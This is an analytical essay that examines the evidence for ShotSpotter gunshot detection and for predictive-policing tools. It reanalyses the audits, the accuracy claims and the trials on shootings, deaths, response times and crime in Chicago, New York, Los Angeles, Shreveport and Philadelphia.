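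New York's records are more informative because police there sort alerts into three groups. According to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight*, published in 2024, police responded to 940 alerts in June 2023. They confirmed 122 as shootings (13%) and judged 47 unfounded (5%), for instance because the noise came from firecrackers. The other 771 (82%) were unconfirmed, meaning police found no evidence for or against a shooting.

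Assuming the police classified the other alerts correctly, the true share of alerts that were gunfire was 122 ÷ 940, or 13%, if none of the unconfirmed alerts were gunfire, and (122 + 771) ÷ 940, or 95%, if all of them were. The audit cannot narrow this range. The Comptroller's headline finding of 13% is therefore the lowest possible figure, not an estimate of accuracy.

The audit does count against the company's advertised false-alert rate of 0.5%. Police judged 5% of the alerts unfounded, and some of the unconfirmed alerts were presumably false too. One month in one city cannot refute an average across all customers, but it suggests that the average would be higher if other cities kept records like these.

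The true figure is between 13% and 95%, depending on how often police find evidence after real gunfire. If they find it half the time, 122 confirmed shootings imply 244 real ones.

| Share of real gunfire that police confirm | Real gunfire among the 940 alerts | Share of alerts that were gunfire |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 122 | 13% |
| 50% | 244 | 26% |
| 20% | 610 | 65% |
| 14% | about 890 | 95% |

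The company can be nearly right, then, only if police fail to confirm about six out of seven real shootings. In a letter to the Comptroller, SoundThinking (2024) gives good reasons why they might often fail. Revolvers don't eject casings, and a gun fired from a car may leave its casings in the car. The people involved may take most of the evidence with them, and witnesses may refuse to talk. The police department made some of the same points and added that later investigation may confirm a shooting that officers could not confirm at the scene. The department doesn't keep the data that would show how often this happens.

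SoundThinking also sent the Comptroller recordings of alerts that police had failed to confirm, and said that even an untrained listener could recognize the gunfire. If so, some unconfirmed alerts were real. But the company chose the recordings, so they can't show what share of the unconfirmed alerts were real. A random sample of the 771, played to outside experts along with recordings of known noises, would have been much better evidence.

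SoundThinking's reply to the Chicago OIG report is less persuasive. *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* argues that an alert is itself "digital evidence" of gunfire. The recording is evidence, but the dispute is about the company's judgment that it contains a gunshot.

### How much gunfire goes unreported

Edgeworth's audits begin with the claim that 88% of gunshot incidents go unreported to police. The figure comes from a 2016 Brookings Institution study by Jillian Carr and Jennifer Doleac, which found that only 12.4% of incidents in Washington, DC, prompted a 911 call. The study used ShotSpotter alerts to count incidents, so it assumes that every alert was gunfire. If 124 of every 1,000 alerts have a matching call and all 1,000 were gunfire, 12.4% of gunfire was reported. But if 500 of the alerts were firecrackers that nobody called about, 124 of the 500 real incidents were reported,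 or 24.8%.

Campaign Zero made this objection, and SoundThinking answered that virtually every alert is a gunshot, citing its 97% accuracy rate. This argument is circular because the rate counts an alert as correct unless police report an error, and when police find nothing, the company says that most gunfire goes unreported.

New York's data allow a partial check. Of the 122 confirmed shootings, 89 had prompted a 911 call, so only 27% went unreported. That figure is probably too low, because a call reporting a shooting is one of the things that can confirm an alert. SoundThinking says 75% to 80% of shootings in New York go unreported, which means 20% to 25% prompt a call. If all 893 alerts that police did not rule out had been gunfire, about 180 to 220 should have had a call and therefore counted as confirmed, but only 89 did. Unless police failed to match many calls to alerts, either much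 more than 80% of the gunfire went unreported that month or many of the unconfirmed alerts were false.

### Missed shootings

New York's contract requires ShotSpotter to detect 90% of outdoor gunfire, excluding shots from guns with silencers and small-caliber weapons. According to the New York City Comptroller, the detection rate is the number of alerts divided by the sum of alerts, shootings that the sensors missed, and shootings that the company wrongly dismissed as other noises. False alarms raise the company's score because the formula treats every alert as detected gunfire.

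In Manhattan in January 2022, the company sent 102 alerts, missed 18 shootings and wrongly dismissed 2. Its score was 102 ÷ 122, or 84%, below the target. If it had also sent 100 alerts for firecrackers, its score would have been 202 ÷ 222, or 91%, enough to meet the target.

Even with this generous formula, the company missed its target in Manhattan in 30 of the 41 months from August 2019 to December 2022. It blamed noise and dense buildings, and said it had moved and replaced sensors. By early 2023 it was meeting the target in all five boroughs. The city enforced the contract to some extent, deducting money for two quarters of 2022. But the contract rewarded the company for catching more shootings and gave it no reason to send fewer false alarms.

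In 2024, reporters from Type Investigations and *South Side Weekly* checked Chicago police records of outdoor shootings and reckless gunfire from January 2023 to August 2024 against ShotSpotter alerts. They found an alert within half a mile and one hour for about 78% of the incidents, and for 70% of the shootings that killed or wounded someone. Those margins are wide enough that an alert for a different sound could easily count as a match. But some of the missed guns may have had silencers, and shootings that police know about may not be typical of all gunfire. A list that the reporters got from the police showed no alert for 41% of shootings, but it may include indoor shootings, which ShotSpotter isn't designed to detect.

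SoundThinking called the underlying data "highly selective and misleading" and said that Chicago police had never found it in breach of its 90% target, although the city had a financial reason to do so. Both sides' numbers can be right because they use different denominators. The reporters found at least 1,180 missed incidents, a little over a fifth of the roughly 5,000 that police knew about. ShotSpotter also sent more than 70,000 alerts in those months. If every alert counts as detected gunfire, the 1,180 misses are less than 2% of the total and the company scores 98%, well above its target.

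### A test of accuracy

To measure accuracy, testers need to know what made each sound. They would fire guns safely at many places in a covered area, and set off firecrackers, nail guns and backfiring engines at others. The company's reviewers would not know when the test was happening, and whoever scored the alerts would not know which sound was which. The test would measure the share of gunshots that produced an alert and the share of other noises that did. Testers would have to repeat it by day and by night, among tall buildings and in open spaces, because the time of day and the surroundings affect how sound travels.

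According to SoundThinking's *ShotSpotter®’s Important Role in Improving Public Safety*, the system located 96% of shots within 15 meters in a live-fire test in Pittsburgh. This is good evidence that it can locate gunfire under the test's conditions, but Max objects that those conditions were easy. The shooters fired in parking lots and playing fields on a quiet autumn night, and the sensors were unusually close together. The test also didn't measure false alarms, and neither did two earlier ones, in 1997 and 2006. On its web page *Has ShotSpotter or any of its customers ever tested the system*, SoundThinking answers the question of whether anyone has tested for false alerts by citing Edgeworth's 0.5%.

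A rival system called SECURES went through a more complete test in Hampton and Newport News, Virginia. According to Max, the US Justice Department and an outside research center ran the test instead of the manufacturer. They fired guns and set off fireworks, so they could measure both missed gunshots and false alarms. They warned that each police department would need to test the system on its own streets. They also concluded from ordinary use that the system was "essentially useless" to police around New Year's Eve and in early July, when people set off fireworks.

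Matthews and colleagues want ShotSpotter to meet IEEE 1012, an engineering standard the US government already uses for critical software. Under its strictest form, testers choose what to test, use their own tools or check any they share with the developer, and have a budget the developer doesn't control. The Edgeworth audits fall well short of this because Edgeworth relied on the company's own decisions about which alerts were errors.

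Even a well-run test would need many noises to support a claim as strong as 0.5%. If reviewers hear 300 noises and mistake none of them for gunfire, their true error rate could still be as high as 1%, which in Chicago would have made about 15% of alerts false. Showing that reviewers mistake no more than one noise in 3,000 for gunfire would take about 9,000 noises with no mistakes. Setting off that many firecrackers would be impractical, but testers could mix recordings of known sounds into the reviewers' ordinary work and use a smaller number of real bangs to test the sensors and software.

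## Gunshot detection: effects on shootings, deaths and response times

Even an accurate detector is useful only if its alerts reduce harm, and SoundThinking has changed its account of how they do. The company originally pitched ShotSpotter as a way to increase arrests and convictions for gun crimes and thereby reduce gun violence, according to Northeastern University, where the criminologist Eric Piza studies gunshot detection. When Campaign Zero objected in 2024 that ShotSpotter does not reduce gun violence, SoundThinking replied that this was the "wrong expectation" because no single tool can prevent gun violence. The company wrote that the system's "main value is in the lives saved," because alerts lead police to wounded people whom nobody has reported.

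SoundThinking is entitled to stop promising that its product reduces violence, but in the same answer it still cited a 30% fall in gun assaults in St. Louis County, Missouri, a 26% fall in aggravated assaults in Winston-Salem, North Carolina, and a 46% fall in gun assaults in Cincinnati. These figures are relevant only if the product should be expected to reduce violence, and in that case studies that found no reduction count against it.

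### Shootings in Chicago and Kansas City

Chicago had the largest system anyone has evaluated. Its sensors covered about 3 square miles in 2012. The city added ten more phases between February 2017 and May 2018, bringing coverage to nearly 137 square miles, about 60% of the city. *Staggered deployment of gunshot detection technology in Chicago, IL* (Connealy, Piza and colleagues, 2024) used monthly counts for each police district from 2008 to 2019 to compare districts that had sensors with a synthetic control. The control was drawn from districts that didn't have sensors yet, weighted to match on earlier gun violence, other crime, poverty, cameras and police activity. The National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency, funded the study.

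Connealy and colleagues found no significant change in fatal shootings, non-fatal shootings, other gun crimes or 911 calls about shots fired. Police did recover about 11% more guns in the covered districts, by the researchers' calculation. Gun recoveries measure police activity rather than harm, however, and the researchers acknowledge that the increase may reflect a wider drive against illegal guns. They suggest that shootings might not fall because police keep the sensors' locations secret, which leaves little to deter anyone, and because an alert comes only after someone has fired.

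Connealy and colleagues conclude that the sensors "had no effect" on shootings, which is a stronger claim than their results support. They estimate 0.91 more fatal shootings per district, with an interval from 0.70 fewer to 2.52 more. They multiply this estimate by the 14 covered areas and report a total of about 13 extra deaths over the whole period. The interval for that total would run from 10 fewer to 35 more, which is implausibly narrow. The covered area had 1,268 fatal shootings between February 2017 and the end of 2019, and chance alone makes a count that size vary by about 70 in either direction.

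Since the researchers analyzed monthly counts, their estimates are more likely to be averages per district per month. A covered area had about 2.6 fatal shootings a month, so the interval for fatal shootings would run from a 27% fall to a 97% rise. For non-fatal shootings, which are much more common, the same conversion gives a 10% fall to a 34% rise. On this reading, the study rules out a large drop in the number of people wounded, but the sensors could still have prevented up to a quarter of the deaths. The 11% figure for guns depends on the same doubtful conversion, so the size of that increase is less certain than the fact that there was one.

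The results for single phases are easy to cherry-pick. In the third phase, for example, non-fatal shootings fell significantly while fatal shootings rose significantly. The researchers ran 55 tests across 11 phases and five outcomes, and about three should have been significant by chance. Instead, 19 were, with some showing increases and others decreases, so the districts were probably diverging for reasons unrelated to the sensors.

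Kansas City, Missouri, installed sensors over about 3.5 square miles in October 2012 and never expanded them, according to *The Impact of Gunshot Detection Technology on Gun Violence* (2023), a federally funded report on both cities. Piza and co-authors compared streets inside that area with a weighted mix of streets elsewhere. They found 22% fewer 911 calls about shots fired, but no change in shootings, gun assaults or gun robberies.

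The drop in calls could mean that people fired guns less often, or that residents stopped calling because they expected the sensors to alert the police. *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* (2026), by SoundThinking's chief executive, Ralph Clark, inadvertently supports the second explanation. Clark notes that 911 calls in Pittsburgh fell by half after the city bought ShotSpotter, and takes this to mean that police now learn only from ShotSpotter about gunfire that residents used to report. If so, a fall in calls, in Kansas City or elsewhere, isn't evidence that gunfire fell.

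### The studies that found less violence

In Winston-Salem, Dennis Mares and Andrew Buettner of Southern Illinois University Edwardsville compared crime before and after the sensors arrived, using another part of the city as a comparison. According to SoundThinking's 2026 summary, they found 24% fewer aggravated assaults and homicides, including about 87 fewer assaults. They estimated that the system returned $15 to $25 for every dollar spent, but this estimate holds only if the sensors caused the decline. Mares's difference-in-differences study of Cincinnati census tracts found 45% fewer reports of gunshots and 46% fewer gun assaults in the tracts with sensors.

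| Place | Comparison group | 911 calls about gunfire | Gun violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | Districts without sensors yet, weighted | No clear change | No clear change |
| Kansas City | Streets without sensors, weighted | 22% fewer | No clear change |
| St. Louis | Similar neighborhoods | About 30% fewer | No clear change in violent crime |
| St. Louis County | Eight police beats | Not given | 30% fewer gun assaults |
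| Winston-Salem | One comparison area | Not given | 24% fewer assaults and homicides |
| Cincinnati | Census tracts | 45% fewer | 46% fewer gun assaults |

The Winston-Salem result is unlikely to be due to chance alone, because 87 assaults are 24% of about 360, a reasonably large base. The choice of comparison area is a bigger concern. Areas that get sensors have usually had the worst shootings and tend to improve anyway, so comparing them with an area with a milder history makes the sensors look better than they are. When the Chicago and Kansas City researchers tried to correct for this with weighting, the effect on victims disappeared, but that doesn't prove the same would happen in Winston-Salem or Cincinnati.

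Connealy and colleagues offer an explanation more favorable to the technology, that sensors may work better in small, carefully chosen areas than across most of a large city. But the areas covered in Kansas City and in Chicago's first phase were also small, and neither had a detectable fall in shootings. It would be unfair to dismiss Mares as a friend of the company, since Mares also co-wrote the St. Louis studies, which found no reduction in violent crime. In its summary, SoundThinking names the federal grant behind the Chicago and Kansas City research but doesn't name a funder for the Winston-Salem study, which it has called independent.

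Critics rely on weak comparisons too. Campaign Zero cites a study of 68 large counties that found no difference in gun homicides between counties with and without ShotSpotter. But sensors usually cover only a few square miles of a county. If they covered the streets where a tenth of a county's gun homicides happen, and prevented a fifth of those, the county's total would fall by 2%, which is far too little for such a study to detect.

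### Eighty-five lives a year

Gunshot sensors could save lives without preventing shootings if police reach the wounded in time to stop the bleeding. The best-known estimate comes from the University of Chicago Crime Lab's *Researchers* (2024), an op-ed rather than a journal paper, which ran in the *Chicago Tribune* on September 11, 2024, days before the city's contract expired. The Crime Lab posted its code so that others could repeat the analysis.

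The researchers compared people shot close to the border between two police districts, one with ShotSpotter and one without. Neighborhoods on either side of a border tend to be alike, so a difference in survival between them is more likely to be due to the sensors than a difference between whole districts would be. After the system went live, the share of victims who died was about 4 percentage points lower on the ShotSpotter side. The overall death rate was 17%. ShotSpotter districts had 2,124 shootings in 2023, so a 4-point reduction there would mean about 85 fewer deaths that year.

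The op-ed gave "roughly speaking, a 3-in-4 chance" that the technology saves about 85 lives a year. That probability can't apply to one exact number, so it must apply to a range. It most naturally means a three-in-four chance that the sensors save some lives, and a one-in-four chance that they save none or that more victims die. This reading assumes that benefit and harm seemed equally likely before anyone looked at the data.

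On that reading, the estimate has a 75% chance of being on the right side of zero, which puts it 0.67 standard errors from zero if the errors follow a bell curve. The standard error is then 4 ÷ 0.67, or about 6 percentage points, and the 95% interval around the estimate of 85 lives saved a year runs from about 330 saved to about 160 lost. If the researchers instead meant that a 75% confidence interval just excludes zero, the 95% interval is narrower but still wide, from about 230 saved to 60 lost.

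The *Tribune*'s editorial board was less careful. Its editorial, which the Star Tribune also ran as *Keep ShotSpotter. New data from Chicago leaves no doubt* (2024), quoted the three-in-four chance but then wrote that the city could "reliably save the lives of 85 of its citizens." Clark's 2026 article also says ShotSpotter "directly contributes" to saving about 85 victims a year, and gives the odds only in an appendix.

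Police figures allow a rough check on the figure of 85 lives saved. In its reply to Campaign Zero, SoundThinking cites a Chicago police analyst's 2024 testimony that ShotSpotter had led police to more than 400 victims in five years, or about 80 a year. Most people who are shot survive, so even if nobody else reported those 80 victims, most of the 85 saved lives would have to come from reaching other victims slightly sooner. This is possible, but it would be a large effect from a small time saving.

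The fatality rate can also improve without anyone being saved. If 17 of 100 recorded victims die, and alerts lead police to 10 more lightly wounded people who would otherwise have gone unrecorded, the rate drops from 17% to 15.5% with the same 17 deaths. Explaining the whole 4-point difference this way would take about 30 extra victims per 100, so this effect probably explains only part of it at most.

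In November 2026, Chau, Cook and colleagues published a fuller analysis as a working paper, *Policy Evaluation Beyond Significance Testing*. Hecke (2026) reports in *Study*, an article for the news site CWB Chicago, that they examined more than 41,000 shooting victims from 2010 to September 2024, again near district borders. The estimate is now about 49 lives a year, which is not statistically significant. The researchers calculate that settling the question with standard methods would take about 87 years of Chicago's data. Precision improves only with the square root of the number of cases, so halving the width of an interval takes four times as many shootings.

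Chau and colleagues argue that a city can't wait that long and should instead consider how likely the benefits are to exceed the costs. The contract cost about $9 million a year, and the federal government values preventing one death at $13.6 million. Chau and colleagues put the chance that the benefits exceeded the costs at between 70% and 99.6%. Using such estimates is a sensible way for a city to decide.

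But the percentages are less impressive than they sound. The system breaks even if it saves two-thirds of a life a year (9 ÷ 13.6), so showing that benefits exceed costs is little harder than showing that it saves any lives on balance. A program with an estimated effect of exactly zero would have nearly a 50% chance of passing that test. The 99.6% figure also assumes that ShotSpotter did not cause more shootings. That is plausible, but an estimate that isn't statistically significant would normally imply at most a 97.5% chance of a benefit, so part of the figure must come from the assumption. The $9 million covers only the contract, not officers' time or any harm to people who called 911 about something else.

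### Faster to gunfire, slower to other calls

SoundThinking's claim about speed has better support. In Kansas City, when an incident produced both an alert and a 911 call, the alert came an average of 93 seconds before the first call. The comparison is strong because both times relate to the same shots. In Durham, North Carolina, the system ran for a year in a three-square-mile area. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Evaluation of Durham’s ShotSpotter Installation* found that the median police response time fell by 1.2 minutes, though the researchers could draw no conclusion about gun violence.

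SoundThinking says that Chicago police arrived about 2.4 minutes sooner when only ShotSpotter reported gunfire than when only a 911 caller did. Those are different incidents, perhaps at different hours and in different neighborhoods, so the sensors may not account for the whole gap.

Each alert also takes officers away from other work. *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology* (Topper and Ferrazares, 2026, *Journal of Human Resources*) examined 911 calls in Chicago unrelated to gunfire. After ShotSpotter was introduced, dispatchers took 22% longer to send an officer to those calls, and officers took 13% longer to arrive. The probability of an arrest fell by 9%.

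In a 2024 draft of the study, Topper and Ferrazares used the staggered rollout to compare changes in response times to the most urgent calls between districts that had received the system and districts that had not. Police were sent to about 70 alerts a day and spent about 20 minutes investigating each one. That takes 23 officer-hours a day if one officer goes to each alert, and about 75 with the number of officers the city usually sent. Response delays were longest when few officers were on duty and when alerts were most frequent, as one would expect if the delays occurred because officers were busy.

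The study has two weaknesses. Chicago opened new police intelligence centers in the same districts at about the same time, and those could have changed how officers spent their time. Officers also failed to record about 45% of their arrival times. But the dispatch times are complete and also show a delay, so the missing arrival times can't explain the whole result.

The delay and the 93-second gain are compatible because they affect different callers. Suppose Ashby has one patrol car free when someone fires a gun at 10:00. An alert sends the car 93 seconds before a neighbor's 911 call would have. At 10:05 a woman reports a man breaking into her house, and she has to wait until the officers finish with the shooting. The alert didn't lengthen her wait, since the neighbor's call would have tied up the car anyway. But if no neighbor would have called, the car would have been free for her at 10:05,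 and she waits about 20 minutes because of the alert.

The delay therefore comes mostly from alerts about sounds that nobody else reports. SoundThinking considers those alerts its main service, and some of them lead to a wounded person. Others lead to an empty street, and how many do depends on the number of false alarms, which the company's 97% accuracy figure doesn't measure. Nobody has weighed the harm these alerts prevent against the harm the delay causes. An estimate of lives saved that counts only shooting victims leaves out people affected by the delay, such as the woman with the burglar.

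### After Chicago turned the sensors off

Chicago ended its contract on September 22, 2024, so researchers could look for the same effects in reverse. In May 2026 the sociologist Robert Vargas published the UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter*, an online map. It compares response times for the most urgent 911 calls, excluding those about gunshots, in the six months before and after the shutdown. In police beats that had lost their sensors, officers arrived 4.2 minutes sooner. Vargas suggested that officers who no longer had to respond to alerts could answer emergencies instead.

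The headline figure, a 4.22-minute improvement in response times, is a before-and-after comparison for the beats that had lost sensors. Response times also improved by 2.04 minutes in beats that never had sensors. Comparing the two groups is a better use of the same data and gives a difference of 2.18 minutes, about half the advertised number. The site does mention that the improvement was roughly twice that of other beats, but it leads with the larger figure.

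Clark, in SoundThinking's reply, points this out and adds that the months before the shutdown were mostly spring and summer, and the months after it autumn and winter. The objection is serious because subtracting the change in the other beats removes the effect of the seasons only if summer slows police equally everywhere, and the beats with sensors have more shootings and probably a bigger summer rush. The site also compares January to September 2024 with the same months of 2025, and finds that response times improved by 2.36 minutes in the beats that lost sensors and 1.10 in the rest, a difference of 1.26 minutes. The seasons thus account for a good part of the effect but not all of it.

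The company's table covers only one year, so it can't support Clark's claim that the original result was a seasonal flip that Chicago "sees every year." In the table, the ShotSpotter beats are slower than the other beats from April to June but level with them in July and August, not slower "throughout the summer," as Clark writes.

Whether the complaint about gunshot calls is right depends on the question. A study of whether alerts delayed other emergencies should leave those calls out, as Topper and Ferrazares did, but a study of whether the shutdown made Chicago safer has to include them, along with unreported shooting victims, who never appear in response-time records. Vargas's analysis addresses only the first question. Axios' *Chicago pols clash over shot detection report* quotes Vargas's defense that the city had bought the system to "reduce crime" and that the critics were moving the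 goal posts. The company did change its promise, but that doesn't make a comparison of response times a test of safety.

The map's crime figures are weaker still. Between the first nine months of 2024 and the same period in 2025, violent crime fell by 11.3% and homicides by 32.1% in beats that had lost their sensors. The site reports nearly the same falls, 11.07% and 33.62%, for beats with crime hotspots, which suggests that violence was declining across much of the city. Without a comparison, we can't tell from these figures whether homicides would have fallen further with the sensors on.

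The map compares unlike neighborhoods, gives no confidence intervals and puts the unadjusted number in the headline. Critics would rightly have dismissed it if a vendor had published it. Mayor Brandon Johnson, who had canceled the contract, said "the data proves we're doing what works," according to City Journal's *A Weak Justification for Dropping ShotSpotter* (2026). Vargas then told a city council committee that the study was not meant to "establish definitive causation," and in June gave the council a figure of about two and a half minutes, as WBBM Newsradio's *ShotSpotter study author breaks down data for City Council* reports. Topper and Ferrazares are still the better source for the claim that alerts slow other calls.

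SoundThinking also applies its standards unevenly. Clark faults the map for having no peer review or statistics, but he cites a newspaper op-ed's figure of 85 lives saved a year as an independent evaluation.

In November 2026, Chicago voters overwhelmingly backed a return to gunshot detection (CBS News, *Chicago voters back return of gunshot detection technology*). Two weeks later, the city council gave the chief procurement officer 30 days to award a contract or explain the delay (Lum, 2026, *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*). If the city draws lots to decide which beats get sensors first, it could learn fairly soon how the sensors affect response times, for gunfire and for every other call. Learning how they affect deaths would still take 87 years.

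## Predictive policing: forecasts, patrols and crime

Professors at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed PredPol, the program later renamed Geolitica, and released it in 2011. For each shift, it marked 500-by-500-foot boxes on a city map for officers to patrol. The company claimed the officers' presence would deter crime. It also said that because the software used no data on race, it "eliminates the possibility for privacy or civil rights violations" seen with rival methods, according to The Markup, a news outlet that investigates technology.

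The claim about crime is harder to test than it looks, because police already know a good deal about where crime happens and can reduce it by patrolling those places. CrimeSolutions rates "hot spots" policing, which concentrates officers where crime is most frequent, as effective at reducing overall crime. A department can find its hot spots by counting last year's crime reports. A forecast is therefore worth paying for only if it picks better places than that count does and patrols there then prevent more crime.

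### How the software picked its boxes

PredPol borrowed a model of earthquake aftershocks. Some places have frequent earthquakes, and each earthquake makes others nearby more likely for a while. Burglary follows a similar pattern, since burglars often return to an area where they have already succeeded. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*, give the expected rate of crime in a box as:

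rate = μ + Σ θω·e^(−ωt)

Here μ is the box's background rate, which the software estimates from the past 365 days of crime reports. The sum has one term for each earlier crime in the box. In each term, t is the number of days since that crime, θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off, and ω determines how quickly the extra risk fades.

Suppose a box averages one burglary every 50 days (μ = 0.02 a day), with θ = 0.2 and ω = 0.1. A burglary yesterday adds 0.2 × 0.1 × e^(−0.1), or about 0.018, which nearly doubles the rate. After a month, the same burglary adds only 0.001. Even at the nearly doubled rate, the box would average about one burglary every 26 days. The software calculated a rate for every box and showed police the 20 boxes with the highest rates.

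### The Los Angeles trial

Mohler and colleagues tested the model in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, a crime analyst and the algorithm separately produced maps with 20 boxes per shift, and officers received one of the two at random. The maps differed only in where the boxes were, and neither the officers nor their commanders knew that there were two kinds. Over 510 days, officers patrolled the algorithm's boxes on 249 days and the analysts' boxes on 261.

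This is a strong design for comparing the two kinds of map. The same officers worked under both conditions, and the researchers counted crime across each whole division, so they would have noticed if burglars had moved to the next street. The paper discloses that five of its seven authors held stock in PredPol. The other two worked for police forces that took part.

To measure accuracy without interference from patrols, the researchers also scored maps that officers never saw, in Los Angeles and in Kent, England. The table gives the share of crime that fell inside the boxes, including the share for a simple map that ranks boxes by their crimes over the past seven days.

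| Place | Random boxes | Analyst | Seven-day map | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southwest Division, Los Angeles | 1.0% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 4.7% |
| Maidstone, Kent | 0.1% | 6.8% | 6.2% | 9.8% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 0.1% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 6.8% |

The algorithm beat the analysts everywhere, by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2, so PredPol's claim to forecast better than these analysts was correct. But the analysts' maps covered only seven days, while the algorithm had a year of data. In Southwest Division, 97% of its boxes stayed in the same place from one day to the next, and 62% were still there a month later. Most of its advantage may have come from identifying the blocks that had crime all year, which a department can do with a spreadsheet. Mohler and colleagues cite other research in which such models beat long-term maps, but their own trial didn't include a long-term map.

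The result for crime is much weaker. Mohler and colleagues report that patrols using the algorithm led to an average 7.4% reduction in burglary, car theft and theft from cars. This figure comes from a regression that relates the number of crimes on a day to the minutes officers spent in the boxes, not from comparing the days that the lottery assigned to each map. On algorithm days, each additional 1,000 minutes of patrol was associated with about one fewer crime. The researchers used that slope to compare an average day with a hypothetical day with no patrol in the boxes.

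Officers patrolled the boxes when they were free, not for randomly assigned amounts of time. They are freer on days with less crime, so the regression would link more patrol to less crime even if the patrols prevented nothing. Mohler and colleagues themselves suggest that incoming calls determined how long officers could stay in a box.

The slope on analyst days was only half as steep and not statistically significant, but the difference between the two slopes could easily be chance. It is 0.51 crimes per 1,000 minutes, with a standard error of 0.67. So even if this problem affects both kinds of day, as they could argue, the shallower slope on analyst days isn't good evidence that the two slopes differ.

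The number of crimes inside the boxes also casts doubt on a 7.4% reduction. In Southwest Division, the algorithm's boxes contained 4.7% of crime when officers were not using them and 3.9% when they were. Inside the boxes, the patrols therefore seem to have prevented less than 1% of the division's crime, and that drop, from 46 crimes to 38, could be due to chance. Most of a 7.4% reduction would need to come from outside the boxes. Patrols may deter crime on nearby streets, but it would be surprising if they deterred several times as much there as in the boxes.

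The paper's tables contain the counts for the randomized comparison. Algorithm days would have had about 1,958 crimes if the crime rate in each division had been the same as on analyst days. They had 1,938, which is 1% fewer. Assuming that crimes happen independently, the 95% interval runs from 7% fewer to 5% more. The software may have prevented somewhat more crime than the analysts did, but the trial doesn't show that it did.

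Official summaries have overstated the result. CrimeSolutions says that crime was 7.4% lower than under patrols based on the analysts' maps, a statistically significant difference, but the trial didn't find this. The Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy's *Micro Places*, an entry in a register of policing research, grades the study "Very Rigorous; Effective." The random assignment was rigorous, but the claim that crime fell isn't based on it. The researchers also projected savings of $17,258,801 a year across Los Angeles. That figure again compares the software with no patrol, and it includes costs that victims would have borne.

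### Shreveport and Philadelphia

An experiment in Shreveport, Louisiana, came closer to testing what a forecast adds to a conventional map. The city's police department built its own statistical model rather than using a vendor's product. The model used past crimes, disorder calls and other data to estimate the chance of a property crime in each 400-foot square over the next month. RAND, a nonprofit research organization, published an evaluation in 2014.

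The department randomly assigned three districts to use the forecasts and three similar districts to carry on as before. Both groups could pay officers overtime for special operations against property crime. The first group sent them to the squares the model had marked, and the second sent them to places where crimes had recently clustered.

Over the seven months of the experiment, property crime fell by about 40 incidents per district where police used forecasts and by about 24 in the other districts, compared with the same months of the previous year. The difference of 16 has a standard error of 54, so the confidence interval runs from about 121 fewer crimes per district to 89 more, from a starting level of about 357. RAND calculated that the experiment had statistical power of only 0.1 to 0.3, meaning a 10% to 30% chance of detecting the effects the researchers considered. Crime would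 have had to fall by about 30% for the experiment to have a good chance of detecting the change.

RAND was right in its main conclusion that there was no statistical evidence of a greater reduction. But at one point its evaluation says that the program "did not reduce property crime," which an experiment this weak cannot establish. The department also did not carry out the program as planned. The monthly strategy meetings never took place, and officer hours on the program fell by almost two-thirds between August and September.

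Two of the districts, under a single commander, had 35% less crime than their comparison districts during the first four months, a statistically significant difference. RAND warns against giving this result much weight, because the researchers looked at many subgroups and periods, and the gap between the two sets of districts had sometimes been just as large before the experiment.

The officers had a simpler explanation for the lack of a clear effect. The marked squares hardly changed from month to month, and officers looking at new maps said they already knew where the hot spots were. Officers in Elgin, Illinois, said much the same about PredPol's maps. Both groups may have been too confident, given how much worse the Los Angeles analysts did than the algorithm. But a more accurate map can reduce crime only if it sends officers somewhere they wouldn't otherwise have gone.

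*The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) tested HunchLab, the commercial program that SoundThinking later bought. The researchers randomly divided 20 police districts into four groups of five. One group had no access to the software. In another, officers heard at the start of each shift which three boxes HunchLab had selected. The other two groups also got a car that did little except patrol those boxes, a marked car in one group and an unmarked car in the other.

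During three months in the summer of 2015, the districts with marked cars had 31% fewer property crimes in and around the boxes than the control districts, with an interval from 73% fewer to 78% more. Districts with unmarked cars or briefings alone had slightly more property crime than the control districts. In a second phase, which covered violent crime, the estimates showed increases with marked cars and with briefings, but the numbers were too small to support firm conclusions.

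The five control districts combined had only 68 property crimes in and around the boxes during the daily eight-hour shifts over the three months, or about 14 per district. A 31% reduction would mean about four fewer crimes in each district, and would require a car and one or two officers every day. Ratcliffe and colleagues say that police should consider whether that is worth the cost. They also call their results "among the first positive robust empirical findings" about such a tactic, but the estimate is not robust, because the true effect could be anything from a 73% fall to a 78% rise.

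Taylor and Ratcliffe (2020), in *Was the pope to blame?*, go further and describe the marked cars as working "practically, but not statistically." The data don't support that distinction, because when a result is compatible with chance, nobody knows whether the patrol worked in practice. More usefully, they considered four ways to redesign the experiment and found that only one, which used larger patrol areas, had acceptable statistical power. This is a problem for vendors because small boxes are attractive for their precision but contain so few crimes that a trial can barely measure an effect.

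The Philadelphia experiment did not fully test HunchLab. The researchers made it mark three boxes in every district, even quiet ones, and varied the boxes slightly so that officers wouldn't get bored. More importantly, no group patrolled boxes chosen from an ordinary crime map. Even a clear success for the marked cars would have shown only that patrols work in the places the software chose, not that it chose better places than the map would have.

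### Chicago's list of people

Chicago's police tried to predict which people, rather than which places, would be involved in gun violence. They developed the Strategic Subjects List with the Illinois Institute of Technology, so this too was a police and university system, not a vendor's product. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated the 2013 pilot, which listed 426 people. The police gave the names to local commanders, who were supposed to intervene before anyone got hurt.

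Saunders and colleagues, who had also evaluated Shreveport for RAND, compared people on the list with similar people who were not on it. People were not put on the list at random, so the comparison's reliability depends on how well the two groups were matched. According to Fortune (2016), people on the list were no more or less likely to become victims of violence, but more likely to be arrested for gun violence. The program had no detectable effect on crime across the city.

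The extra arrests don't show that the list identified dangerous people. Privacy International's *Chicago violence prediction list fails to deliver* reports that interviews suggested detectives investigated the people on the list first after a shooting. If so, police would probably arrest more of them even if the list were no better than chance. The arrests may have solved crimes, but the promise was that the program would prevent shootings.

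Chicago's police replied that the study had not tested the predictive model. That is fair, because a list could identify the right people and still fail if commanders did nothing useful with it. John Hollywood, one of the researchers, also blamed the failure more on how police had used the list than on the idea of prediction.

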